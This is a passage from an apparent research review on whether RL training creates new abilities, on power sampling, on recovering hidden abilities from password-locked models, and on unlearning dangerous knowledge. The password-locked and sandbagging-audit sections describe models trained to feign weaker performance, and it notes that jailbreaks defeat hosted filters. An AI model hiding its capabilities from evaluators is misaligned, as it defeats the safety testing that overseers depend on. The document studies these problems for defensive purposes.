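Standard benchmarks may be a poor test of whether training adds new abilities. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that when a base model already solves most problems within a moderate number of attempts, it has little need to learn anything new during training. They therefore built a task that no pretraining text could have contained. They invented 25 functions that transform a string of letters, gave them meaningless names such as func_16, and taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each one does. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems that apply two functions in a row, rewarding only a correct final string. The test problems used functions that had not appeared during reinforcement learning.

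After reinforcement learning on problems with only two functions, the model's accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on problems with three functions and from about 1% to 15% on problems with four. Reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy on these longer problems near zero. The researchers also used the two-function problems for rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on those of its own answers that pass a check. Accuracy on three-function problems then never exceeded 2.6%. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the answers a filter selects, so its failure suggests that reinforcement learning did more here than reproduce a selection.

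The pass@k curves explain part of the disagreement with Yue and colleagues. On the easiest problems, the starting model caught up with the trained model as *k* grew, but on problems with three or more functions, the trained model kept a clear lead even with more samples. The starting model already solved a few three-function problems, so not all of the improvement was new ability.

The skill also transferred to Countdown. A model that had learned the game's basic operations but never trained on combining them reached 35% on three-number problems after reinforcement learning on the string task. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a related experiment in which the researchers knew the whole pretraining distribution. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more samples. With rejection fine-tuning,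 performance improved early and then leveled off.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) started from a task on which the model had no visible success. Each puzzle requires a small program, written in a programming language the researchers designed, that sorts robots by the colors on their tapes. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 0% on 100 test puzzles at pass@128. If that means all 12,800 attempts failed, the average success rate was probably below 0.023%.

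Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward stalled because there were no successes to reinforce. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This helped for about 100 steps and then leveled off, with almost no complete solutions. At that point they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the rate jumped, and the trained model eventually solved all 100 test puzzles.

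The model never saw a worked solution. Partial credit led it to programs that the base model almost never produced, and best-of-128 sampling from the base model would have returned nothing correct. On a harder family of puzzles, however, partial credit raised the share of test cases passed but never produced a complete solution. Practice on an easier family helped only if its puzzles required similar pattern matching.

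Sun and colleagues also trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls. After training, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined features it had practiced separately, up from almost none. On problems that needed a different approach, it still solved almost none.

*KARL* (2026), a report by the software company Databricks, describes reinforcement learning on a much larger open model, GLM 4.5 Air, which has about 106 billion parameters. The researchers trained it as an agent that answers questions by searching large document collections. After three rounds of training on biomedical reports, its best of two attempts scored higher than the base model's best of 16. In another experiment, the base model failed all 16 attempts on some prompts, which the researchers then left out of training. The trained agent solved 37.2% of these at least once in 16 attempts.

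Sixteen attempts is a small number for this question, since Yue and colleagues often saw base models overtake trained ones only after tens or hundreds. Failing 16 times in a row is consistent with a success rate of up to 17%, so some of the 37.2% would probably have moved up if the researchers had sampled the base model again. Still, the trained agent's lead did not disappear as *k* rose to 16, and none of the prompts that the base model always solved became unsolvable after training.

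In *KARL*, supervised training carried over less well to new tasks than reinforcement learning did, although it had kept more solutions within reach in the math experiment by Wu and colleagues. The Databricks researchers fine-tuned the base model on answers from agents that each specialized in one task. Combining several attempts raised this model's score from 69.1 to 75.3 on the tasks it had trained on, but only from 59.4 to 59.6 on others. The agent trained with reinforcement learning improved on both.

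### What the base model can already do

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile these results. In Qu's view, whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities has no general answer, because it depends on the base model and the task. Qu proposes measuring two things before training. The first is how often complete correct solutions turn up within a feasible number of samples. The second is how reliably the model performs each component skill when the prompt sets up that step. Together they define three regimes:

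| Regime | Component skills | Complete solutions in samples | Expected result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Reliable | Common enough to find | Higher pass@1, little change at large *k* |
| Composition-limited | Reliable | Rare or absent | Gains at every *k* if some samples succeed, otherwise none |
| Acquisition-limited | At least one missing or unreliable | Rare or absent | Little or nothing until the model learns the missing skill |

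On most standard math benchmarks, reinforcement learning amplified abilities that the models tested by Yue and colleagues already had. On the three-function problems, the difficulty seems to lie in composing the functions. Yuan and colleagues succeeded on these because they trained on two-function problems, some of which the model could already solve, and the skill then generalized to longer problems.

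Qu tested the framework with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Each problem combines two to four operations and uses both kinds. Qu first gave three small models different amounts of supervised training, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each. The table shows single-attempt accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

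| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Both operations separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 19.2% → 86.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% |
| First only, plus 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.5% → 39.9% | 0.1% → 23.4% |

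Three models that had learned the two operations separately performed each one almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts. Two of them stayed at zero after reinforcement learning. When Qwen3-1.7B was first trained on a hundred examples that combined the two operations, reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 6.4% to 45.2%. Its pass@64 rose from 18% to 48%, so it also solved problems that it had not solved in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning.

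Gemma seemed to be an exception, since it improved without any combined examples. But Qu later found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of its 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 samples before reinforcement learning began. Those few successes probably gave training something to reinforce. They didn't show up on the test problems, so a score of zero on a test set doesn't show that a model has no successes to reinforce.

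The last row of the table is a problem for the framework's second measurement. The three models in that row used the second operation inside complete solutions but almost always failed when asked for it alone. By Qu's measure they lacked a necessary skill, yet reinforcement learning improved all three. Qu accepts that the experiment doesn't show measuring component skills improves predictions over measuring complete solutions alone.

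Other experiments also found that practicing skills separately is usually not enough for a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on individual math skills became good at each but mostly failed on problems that needed two together. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), He, Li and colleagues had models insert and delete items in data structures. Training on single operations did little for long sequences, but training on sequences generally improved both. On string problems with four functions in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), accuracy stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. Supervised practice on combinations brought it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half the total token budget.

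Amplification can also mean learning when to use each known method. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve arithmetic puzzles. One worked forward, one worked backward, and one used either method at random. All three started at about 80% accuracy. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the forward-only version leveled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%, while the version trained on both exceeded 95%. It had learned to match the method to the puzzle, and the researchers saw no new method emerge.

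When a model's samples contain no successes, a small number of solutions from a teacher can supply them. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems at the edge of what each model could solve in 256 attempts. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

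### How far the evidence goes

The evidence that reinforcement learning mainly improves reliability is strongest for math and programming problems that the base model already solves occasionally. This evidence comes from many models, with up to 32 billion parameters. But reinforcement learning can also teach a model to solve problems that the base model would not solve in any realistic number of samples. It clearly did so on the robot-sorting puzzles, although success there depended on partial credit.

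The evidence for the explanation in terms of regimes comes mostly from much smaller models. Qu's models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the other experiments that isolate composition used models with 8 billion or fewer, mostly on artificial tasks whose component skills the researchers could list in advance. The detailed Countdown results come from 3-billion-parameter models, with only partial checks at 7 and 14 billion. In the question-by-question comparison, the 14-billion-parameter models had far smaller net losses than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, but their training also differed, so size may not be the reason. The KARL agents are the only much larger case, and researchers allowed at most 16 attempts per question when testing whether the agents solve problems that the base model can't.

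Larger training runs could also change which regime a task falls into, because they draw more samples and so can find rarer solutions.

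## Eliciting latent capabilities

A model that fails a task may still be able to do it. We call an ability rare if the model gives a good answer to the prompt at hand only once in a hundred or a thousand tries. We call it hidden if the model shows it readily in response to some other prompt but almost never in response to this one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For translating French words, telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not.

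Selection can find a rare ability if a scorer can recognize success. At a success rate of *p*, this takes about 1/*p* samples on average, which can be impractically many for a hidden ability. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time with the right prompt, but once in a billion samples with the ordinary one. Without the right prompt, selection would need about a billion samples instead of two. If nobody can find a better prompt, training may still make the ability appear under the ordinary one.

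### Power sampling, step by step

Many tasks have no reliable scorer. Power sampling uses the base model's own probabilities instead. It aims at the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole output to a power α and rescales. Karan and Du build an answer in up to 16 blocks of 192 tokens, as follows:

1. The base model writes the next block at a temperature of 1/α.
2. The program picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
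3. The program keeps either the old text or the new one, according to the rule below.
4. After ten such rewrites, the program moves on to the next block.

If *y* is the old text, *y*′ the new one, and *q*(*y*′ | *y*) the chance of proposing *y*′ when the current text is *y*, the program accepts the rewrite with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y')^{\alpha}}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{q(y \mid y')}{q(y' \mid y)}\right)$$

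The second fraction corrects for the model proposing some rewrites more often than others. If the model wrote its proposals at the ordinary temperature of 1, the product of the two fractions would be the ratio of the rewrite's probability to the current text's, raised to the power α − 1. With α = 4, the value Karan and Du preferred, the program would always accept a more probable rewrite and would accept a rewrite half as probable as the current text one time in eight.

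Lowering the temperature sharpens each token's distribution without regard to what follows. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, give the exact difference. Under the power distribution, the probability of choosing token *v* next is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid \text{text so far})^{\alpha} \cdot \zeta(v), \qquad \zeta(v) = \sum_{z} \pi_{\text{base}}(z \mid \text{text so far}, v)^{\alpha}$$

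where *z* runs over all possible continuations after *v*. Low-temperature sampling uses only the first factor. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, but one has a single certain continuation and the other has eight equally likely ones. With α = 4, ζ is 1 for the first token and 8 × (1/8)<sup>4</sup>, or 1/512, for the second. The power distribution therefore favors the first token by 512 to 1, while low-temperature sampling treats them equally. Ji and colleagues estimate ζ by sampling a few continuations for each leading candidate, which made generation more than ten times faster than Karan and Du's procedure.

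Favoring confident continuations helps only if they tend to be right. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* shows that the gain depends on the covariance between an output's correctness *r* and its log-probability. For a small increase in α, the relation is

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}\big(r(y),\ \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\big)$$

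If the model's most probable answers to a question are wrong, the covariance can be negative, and sharpening then makes its accuracy worse.

### How well power sampling works

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, on three small models. They trained the GRPO versions only on math problems. MATH500 contains competition math problems, HumanEval tests Python programming, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The scores are percentages correct, with one answer per question.

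| Model and benchmark | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
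| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

On math, GRPO beat power sampling by three to four points for the two Qwen models. On programming, power sampling did better for all three models, although GRPO was at a disadvantage there because it trained the models only on math. Phi-3.5-mini is a weak comparison, since GRPO barely improved its math and made its programming worse. The results show that the Qwen models could already solve many problems that they usually got wrong at ordinary settings. But lowering the temperature, which requires no extra computation, gives 60–80% of power sampling's gain on math. The full procedure generates nearly nine times as many tokens for a typical math answer.

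In October 2026, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argued in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that such samplers don't reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. When they ran Karan and Du's procedure for 400 steps at high α, it got stuck on high-probability text and accepted almost only rewrites that were more probable. They found a similar problem in a faster method that writes 64 drafts in parallel, weights them, and periodically replaces low-weight drafts with copies of high-weight ones. Within 64 tokens, the weights became so uneven that the 64 drafts were equivalent to only about eight equally weighted ones. By the end, the surviving drafts had only six distinct beginnings among them.

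If these samplers mainly search for probable text, a simpler search should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues tested a variant of best-of-n that generates 16 drafts at low temperature. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four most probable drafts and copies them to get back to 16. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.0% with ordinary sampling, 63.1% at low temperature, 70.0% with this variant and 70.6% with the parallel sampler. On GPQA, the variant scored two or three points below the parallel sampler, but ordinary best-of-n, which ranks finished answers by average log-probability per token, scored slightly above both. Talwar and colleagues didn't compare accuracy with Karan and Du's slower procedure, so the evidence that it also mainly searches for probable text comes from its behavior during sampling.

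They also fine-tuned models directly toward the power distribution to test whether it is a good target. With α = 4, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, compared with 75.4% and 35.1% when sampled at low temperature. Phi-3.5-mini scored 43.6% on MATH500 after this training, below the 46.6% it reached with the parallel sampler, and neither method clearly helped it on GPQA. Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training collapsed into very short answers. Each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, so the power distribution favors short texts. The samplers avoided this collapse only because they did not sample accurately from the power distribution.

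Lighter fine-tuning, with α = 1.5, increased the number of MATH500 problems that the instruction-trained Qwen model solved at least once in a large number of attempts, whereas α = 4 reduced it. Mild sharpening probably prevents some of the stray tokens that make long solutions fail, without suppressing less common approaches. If so, the training helped the model complete solutions that it seldom completes with ordinary sampling. The evidence comes from only one model and one benchmark.

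On harder problems, a model may have little latent capability for power sampling to elicit. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of Karan and Du's procedure on Qwen3-4B-Base with AIME math problems. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling and ordinary sampling both scored 10.0%. On 30 problems from 2025, power sampling raised the score from 9.6% to 13.8%, but always choosing the most probable token did nearly as well, at 13.3%. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

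### Password-locked models

To test methods for recovering hidden abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by fine-tuning them to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For example, a programming model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion, when the password was missing. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the result with the model's score when it had the password.

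The researchers used four main tasks: programming, competition math, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration, repeated many times, was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a full written answer is harder to memorize and more informative than a multiple-choice one, which carries at most two bits of information when there are four options.

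Recovery also spread to problems that the demonstrations didn't cover. Training on 512 demonstrations from one area of math worked about as well in the other areas as training on demonstrations from all areas. In a model with both programming and math locked, demonstrations of one also helped recover the other. Recovery usually spread even when each area had its own password, although these locks were weaker to begin with. On MMLU, how much recovery spread varied by subject.

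The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but usually remained well below their password scores, regardless of the number of demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of some real safety tests. For example, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

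Reinforcement learning can work without demonstrations, but only if the model sometimes succeeds. In one method, the model answered 640 problems per round and then trained on the 64 best answers, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did much worse on math, because Pythia-1B is so bad at math that a model imitating it rarely produced a correct solution. When the researchers had a model imitate random tokens instead, there were generally no successes to reinforce. Fine-tuning first on a few demonstrations of middling quality often made reinforcement learning faster and more successful.

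These models may be easier to unlock than models with naturally hidden abilities, because the researchers had trained them to do the task well whenever the password appeared. Fine-tuning also tends to make shallow changes that later training can easily undo. To check this, the researchers trained small models from scratch with the lock in place, on a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked by fine-tuning, but still not much.

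### Larger models and evaluators' practice

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found similar results with a model ten times as large. They studied two password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B. For each task, they fine-tuned the models on one correct transcript from a stronger model. On the tasks with locked abilities, both models then scored at least as high without the password as they had with it.

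Recovery spread across tasks less reliably than in 2024. For one model, a demonstration of almost any task improved performance on the others, but the second model improved on its locked task only when the demonstration came from that task. Prompting was less reliable than training because different models responded to different prompts, and even irrelevant text sometimes raised scores. Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers to fine-tune on the same kind of task they want to measure.

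Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common approaches to testing for dangerous capabilities. One is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and perhaps give it tools. This is convenient because one model can serve for many tests. The other is to fine-tune a model for the dangerous task being tested. The password experiments are evidence for fine-tuning where good demonstrations exist, but fine-tuning takes more work for each capability.

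Good demonstrations may not exist for open-ended work such as research, or for tasks the model can do better than any available expert. Taylor and colleagues also warn that training a reasoning model on another model's transcripts may disrupt its own way of reasoning. They suggest reinforcement learning as an alternative if evaluators can judge the answers reliably. But reinforcement learning can fail to elicit an ability the model already has, as its trouble with math in 2024 shows.

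### Revealing an ability or teaching it

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake of treating an ability that fine-tuning taught a model as one it already had. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, a single demonstration of tic-tac-toe brought most models close to a perfect score, including models with no locked abilities. But the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the demonstrated moves. For the second locked model, one demonstration of a cybersecurity task raised the score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13, so most of the gain from the demonstration can't come from undoing the lock. Part of it may be a selection effect, because the researchers kept whichever stage of training scored best on the test.

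Li and Liu point out that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each either elicit a capability the model already has or teach it a new one, so the type of training doesn't show which has happened. A better clue is how much the model must learn from the training data before it improves.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure this. A model's loss on an example, in bits, is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability it gives the correct answer. Let ℓ<sub>i</sub> be the loss on example *i* just before the model trains on it, and let *L*<sub>test</sub> be the finished model's average loss on new examples. The excess description length of *n* examples is

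$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Suppose two models start with a loss of 2 bits, which means giving the correct answer a 25% probability, and end at 0.1 bits, or 93%. The first reaches the lower loss after three examples, so its excess over the final loss totals 3 × 1.9 = 5.7 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, for a total excess of about 950 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the first model probably had the ability already and only needed examples to specify the task. For instance, "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example can show which type of answer is wanted.

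The amount of information a model absorbs per example also changes differently for existing and new abilities as the dataset grows. For an ability the model already has, it falls from the start, because the first few examples provide most of what the model needs. For a new ability with several parts, it can rise at first, because later examples help the model combine what it has learned. The evidence comes from experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with models of up to 14 billion parameters. In one experiment, Donoway and colleagues taught a model a prerequisite skill, such as multiplication in a certain notation, before the main task. The model then learned the main task as if it could already do it, and the information needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

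The abstract of the companion paper, *Bits That Count*, reports that a few bits in a single example can often elicit much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the number of trainable weights instead. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the gain from fine-tuning. Even at 32 bits each, 100 weights can store just 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph, so most of what the model needed for that improvement must already have been in the other weights.

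A model's ability to recall an isolated fact can be partial. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes teaching models the code numbers of medical terms, which nobody could work out from the terms. The models learned a code more readily if they already weakly associated it with its term. One model could have such an association where another had none, so the same training data may mostly bring out existing knowledge in one model and teach new facts to the other.

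Several controls help separate the two effects:

- **Shuffled answers.** If an evaluator randomly reassigns the correct answers in the training data, no useful rule remains to learn, and the excess description length should fall to nearly zero. This check separates real learning from memorization, but it can't tell whether the learned ability is new.
- **Answer format.** A model may fail only because it doesn't use the expected format, and learning the format can look like a sudden gain in ability. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.
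- **A comparison model.** If a model known to lack the ability improves just as much on the same data, the data probably taught it. The difficulty is finding such a model. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model gained ten points on a set of reasoning puzzles after training on one programming transcript.
- **Transfer to other tasks.** That gain was probably not new knowledge, because one programming transcript contains little about reasoning puzzles. When training improves a task that the data doesn't cover, it has more likely revealed an ability than taught one. A lack of transfer is harder to interpret, since the second locked model showed almost none.

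Some safety decisions don't depend on whether training revealed an ability or taught it. If anyone with 50 examples and a rented computer can make a public model dangerous, the developer has to treat it as dangerous. The distinction matters more for predicting how much data and computation training will need. Donoway and colleagues note that bringing out a latent ability may take very little of either, whereas teaching a new one takes larger and more predictable amounts.

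### What a failed elicitation shows

How strongly a failed search suggests that a model lacks a capability depends on the search method. If a model fails *n* times in a row on one prompt, its success rate on that prompt is probably below 3/*n*. That limit doesn't apply to other prompts, and Greenblatt and colleagues concede that, under their definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because someone may later find a prompt that works.

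Failure after fine-tuning on good demonstrations is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability, because this method has recovered known hidden abilities. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some ability. A failure lowers that chance to about 4% if the method finds such abilities 90% of the time when they are present, but only to about 18% if it finds them half the time.

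An evaluator can estimate a method's detection rate by trying it on models with known hidden abilities, ideally of similar size and on similar tasks. For math in 2024, such a test would have shown that reinforcement learning alone was unreliable, because it often failed to bring out the ability in password-locked models that had it. The estimate may be too optimistic if naturally hidden abilities are harder to recover than password-locked ones.

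Even when a model reliably fails a test, the result holds only for the resources the evaluator used. Greenblatt and colleagues designed their tests to find abilities that some prompt could bring out. The tests don't measure what a model could do with web search or other tools, in a larger agent system, or after a long training run that teaches it something new. If a developer publishes the weights, other people can try all of these methods with better demonstrations and more computation than the evaluator had.

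## Removing dangerous capabilities

Developers who say they have removed a dangerous capability may mean any of four things. A filter may block the harmful output after the model writes it. The model may still give the output to users, but very rarely. The weights may still store the knowledge behind the output, but ordinary prompts no longer bring it out. Or the knowledge may be absent from the weights.

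Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, explain absence with an example. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose its founders had waited until 1949, and the model had learned that date instead. If the weights after removal would be no different, they contain no information about which year is right. In symbols, removal is complete when

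$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where *Y* is the correct answer, θ the original weights and *U* the removal procedure. *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Even when a model lacks the relevant knowledge, the right answer stays in its support, because the model can still guess it. A model guessing between two years, for example, gives each a probability of about 50%. But the probability of guessing right can be very low. If a procedure depends on twenty independent two-way choices, a model that guesses each one would get the whole procedure right about once in a million tries.

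### Hosted models and released weights

Selection can block an output or make it unlikely, but it doesn't remove the knowledge from the weights. It also protects only while the developer controls the sampling. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can filter every reply before users see it, but if it releases the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes external safeguards of this kind as trivial to disable on open-weight models.

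In the three-answer example, someone who downloads the weights gets the harmful answer back at its old rate of 0.1%, and can use selection to search for it. The company can't recall downloaded copies.

Selection can fail even on a hosted model. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards, are easy to find and defeat the classifiers on hosted models. But when someone discovers a jailbreak, the developer can update the filter for every user.

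Selection is also easy to reverse. If a filter blocks too much legitimate vaccine research, the developer can loosen it the same day or switch it off for a trusted laboratory, and the model will be as good at biology as before. Changing the weights, however, can damage related abilities. *SoSBench* (2025), a test of safety in six scientific fields, found that unlearning biology and chemistry made models safer but could harm their performance on tasks that require a lot of scientific knowledge.

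### How unlearning works

Unlearning starts from a trained model and two collections of text. The forget set contains the unwanted knowledge, and the retain set contains material the model should still handle well.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by moving the weights in the direction that makes the forget set less likely. In the toy model whose only adjustable numbers are the logits of the three answers, one step of size 1 against the harmful answer lowers its probability from 0.1% to 0.014%. It also lowers the probability of the excellent answer from 1% to 0.38%, although nobody trained against it, because the update mostly raises the logit of the ordinary answer.

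A method called gradient difference limits such damage by adding ordinary training on the retain set. It minimizes

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

where each loss on the right is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in that set, and α sets how much the retained material counts.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) disrupts the model's internal activations instead of its outputs. Let *h*(*x*) be the activations that a chosen layer computes from text *x*, *h*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) the original model's activations, and *u* a fixed random vector. RMU minimizes

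$$\lVert h(x_{\text{forget}}) - u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert h(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_0(x_{\text{retain}}) \rVert^2$$

One method trains the model so that its later layers receive something close to noise on a forbidden topic. Circuit breaking, a related method, pushes the model's activations on harmful text to be at right angles to what they were before training.

Researchers often test the result on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves. A low score doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports lowering a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the security questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, where guessing would give 25%. The model's score on a general knowledge exam fell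 by less than one point. The method redirects activations while the model runs and doesn't change the weights, so all the knowledge was still in them.

### Testing whether knowledge is hidden or gone

Fine-tuning can bring out hidden abilities, so it can also test whether an ability has been removed. But fine-tuning on the removed facts might teach them again. Deeb and Roger avoid this by using facts that don't help the model guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the 20th century. They make the model unlearn all the facts, retrain it on 628 of them, and test it on 157 others. If the model recovers those 157, its weights must still have contained them.

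They applied this test in 2024 to Llama 3 8B after unlearning with gradient difference, RMU or a method that trains on wrong answers. When unlearning had lowered accuracy on retained material by at most 5%, the retrained models' accuracy on facts learned in pretraining was at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. Much of the knowledge of dates returned even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on retained material to 25%.

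The results differed for randomly generated birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Retraining recovered less than 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, but it still recovered most after RMU. Knowledge from fine-tuning may be easier to erase, so tests that use it can make an unlearning method look better than it is.

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each neuron in an unlearned model raised or lowered the probability of the answer the model was trained to forget. If unlearning erased knowledge, the neurons that support the answer should lose influence. In most cases those neurons stayed largely intact, and the larger change was that other neurons came to suppress the answer. Later training can disturb the suppressing neurons and make the knowledge accessible again.

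Their own method, SSIUU, penalizes the growth of suppressing influence during unlearning. They tested it on facts about celebrities with Llama 3.2 3B, which answered 91.9% of the questions correctly before unlearning and none after. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten facts after three kinds of retraining, none of which used facts from the test.

| Method | Retrained on 10% of the forgotten facts | Retrained on 30% | Retrained on ordinary instructions |
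|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| Negative preference optimization | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% |

Negative preference optimization treats the answers to be forgotten as ones a rater rejected. It held up nearly as well as SSIUU here, but on Qwen2.5 3B, its accuracy rose to 47.9% after retraining on 30% of the facts. With SSIUU, accuracy reached 29.4% in the same test, so SSIUU reduced the recovery but didn't prevent it.

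Other recent papers also report progress. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes an addition that reduced recovery for all four existing methods it was combined with, and *RepSelect* (2026) reports a method that withstood a standard fine-tuning attack over ten passes through the data. But Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* that twenty forgotten examples were enough to bring back a substantial part of the rest for every method they evaluated. Their examples were about invented authors, whose details a model has to learn by fine-tuning, so this should have been one of the easier tests.

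### Copying only the behavior

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show that a model's outputs can't prove a capability has been removed, even if they perfectly match those of a model that never had it. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's token probabilities on both English and Korean text, until the KL divergence between them was close to zero. The two models now behaved almost identically, but when the researchers fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

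A third model started from random weights and learned to match the same outputs. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. This kind of training, called distillation, copies a model's behavior without copying the weights that hold its hidden knowledge.

A developer can try to remove a capability by applying ordinary unlearning, which hides it, and then distilling the result into a fresh model. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on Korean and on multiplication and division, the fresh models relearned the capabilities far more slowly than the unlearned ones, and in some cases about as slowly as models that had never seen the data.

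Distilling into a fresh model costs about as much as pretraining, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting again. They shrink its weights, mix in random noise, and repair the model by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

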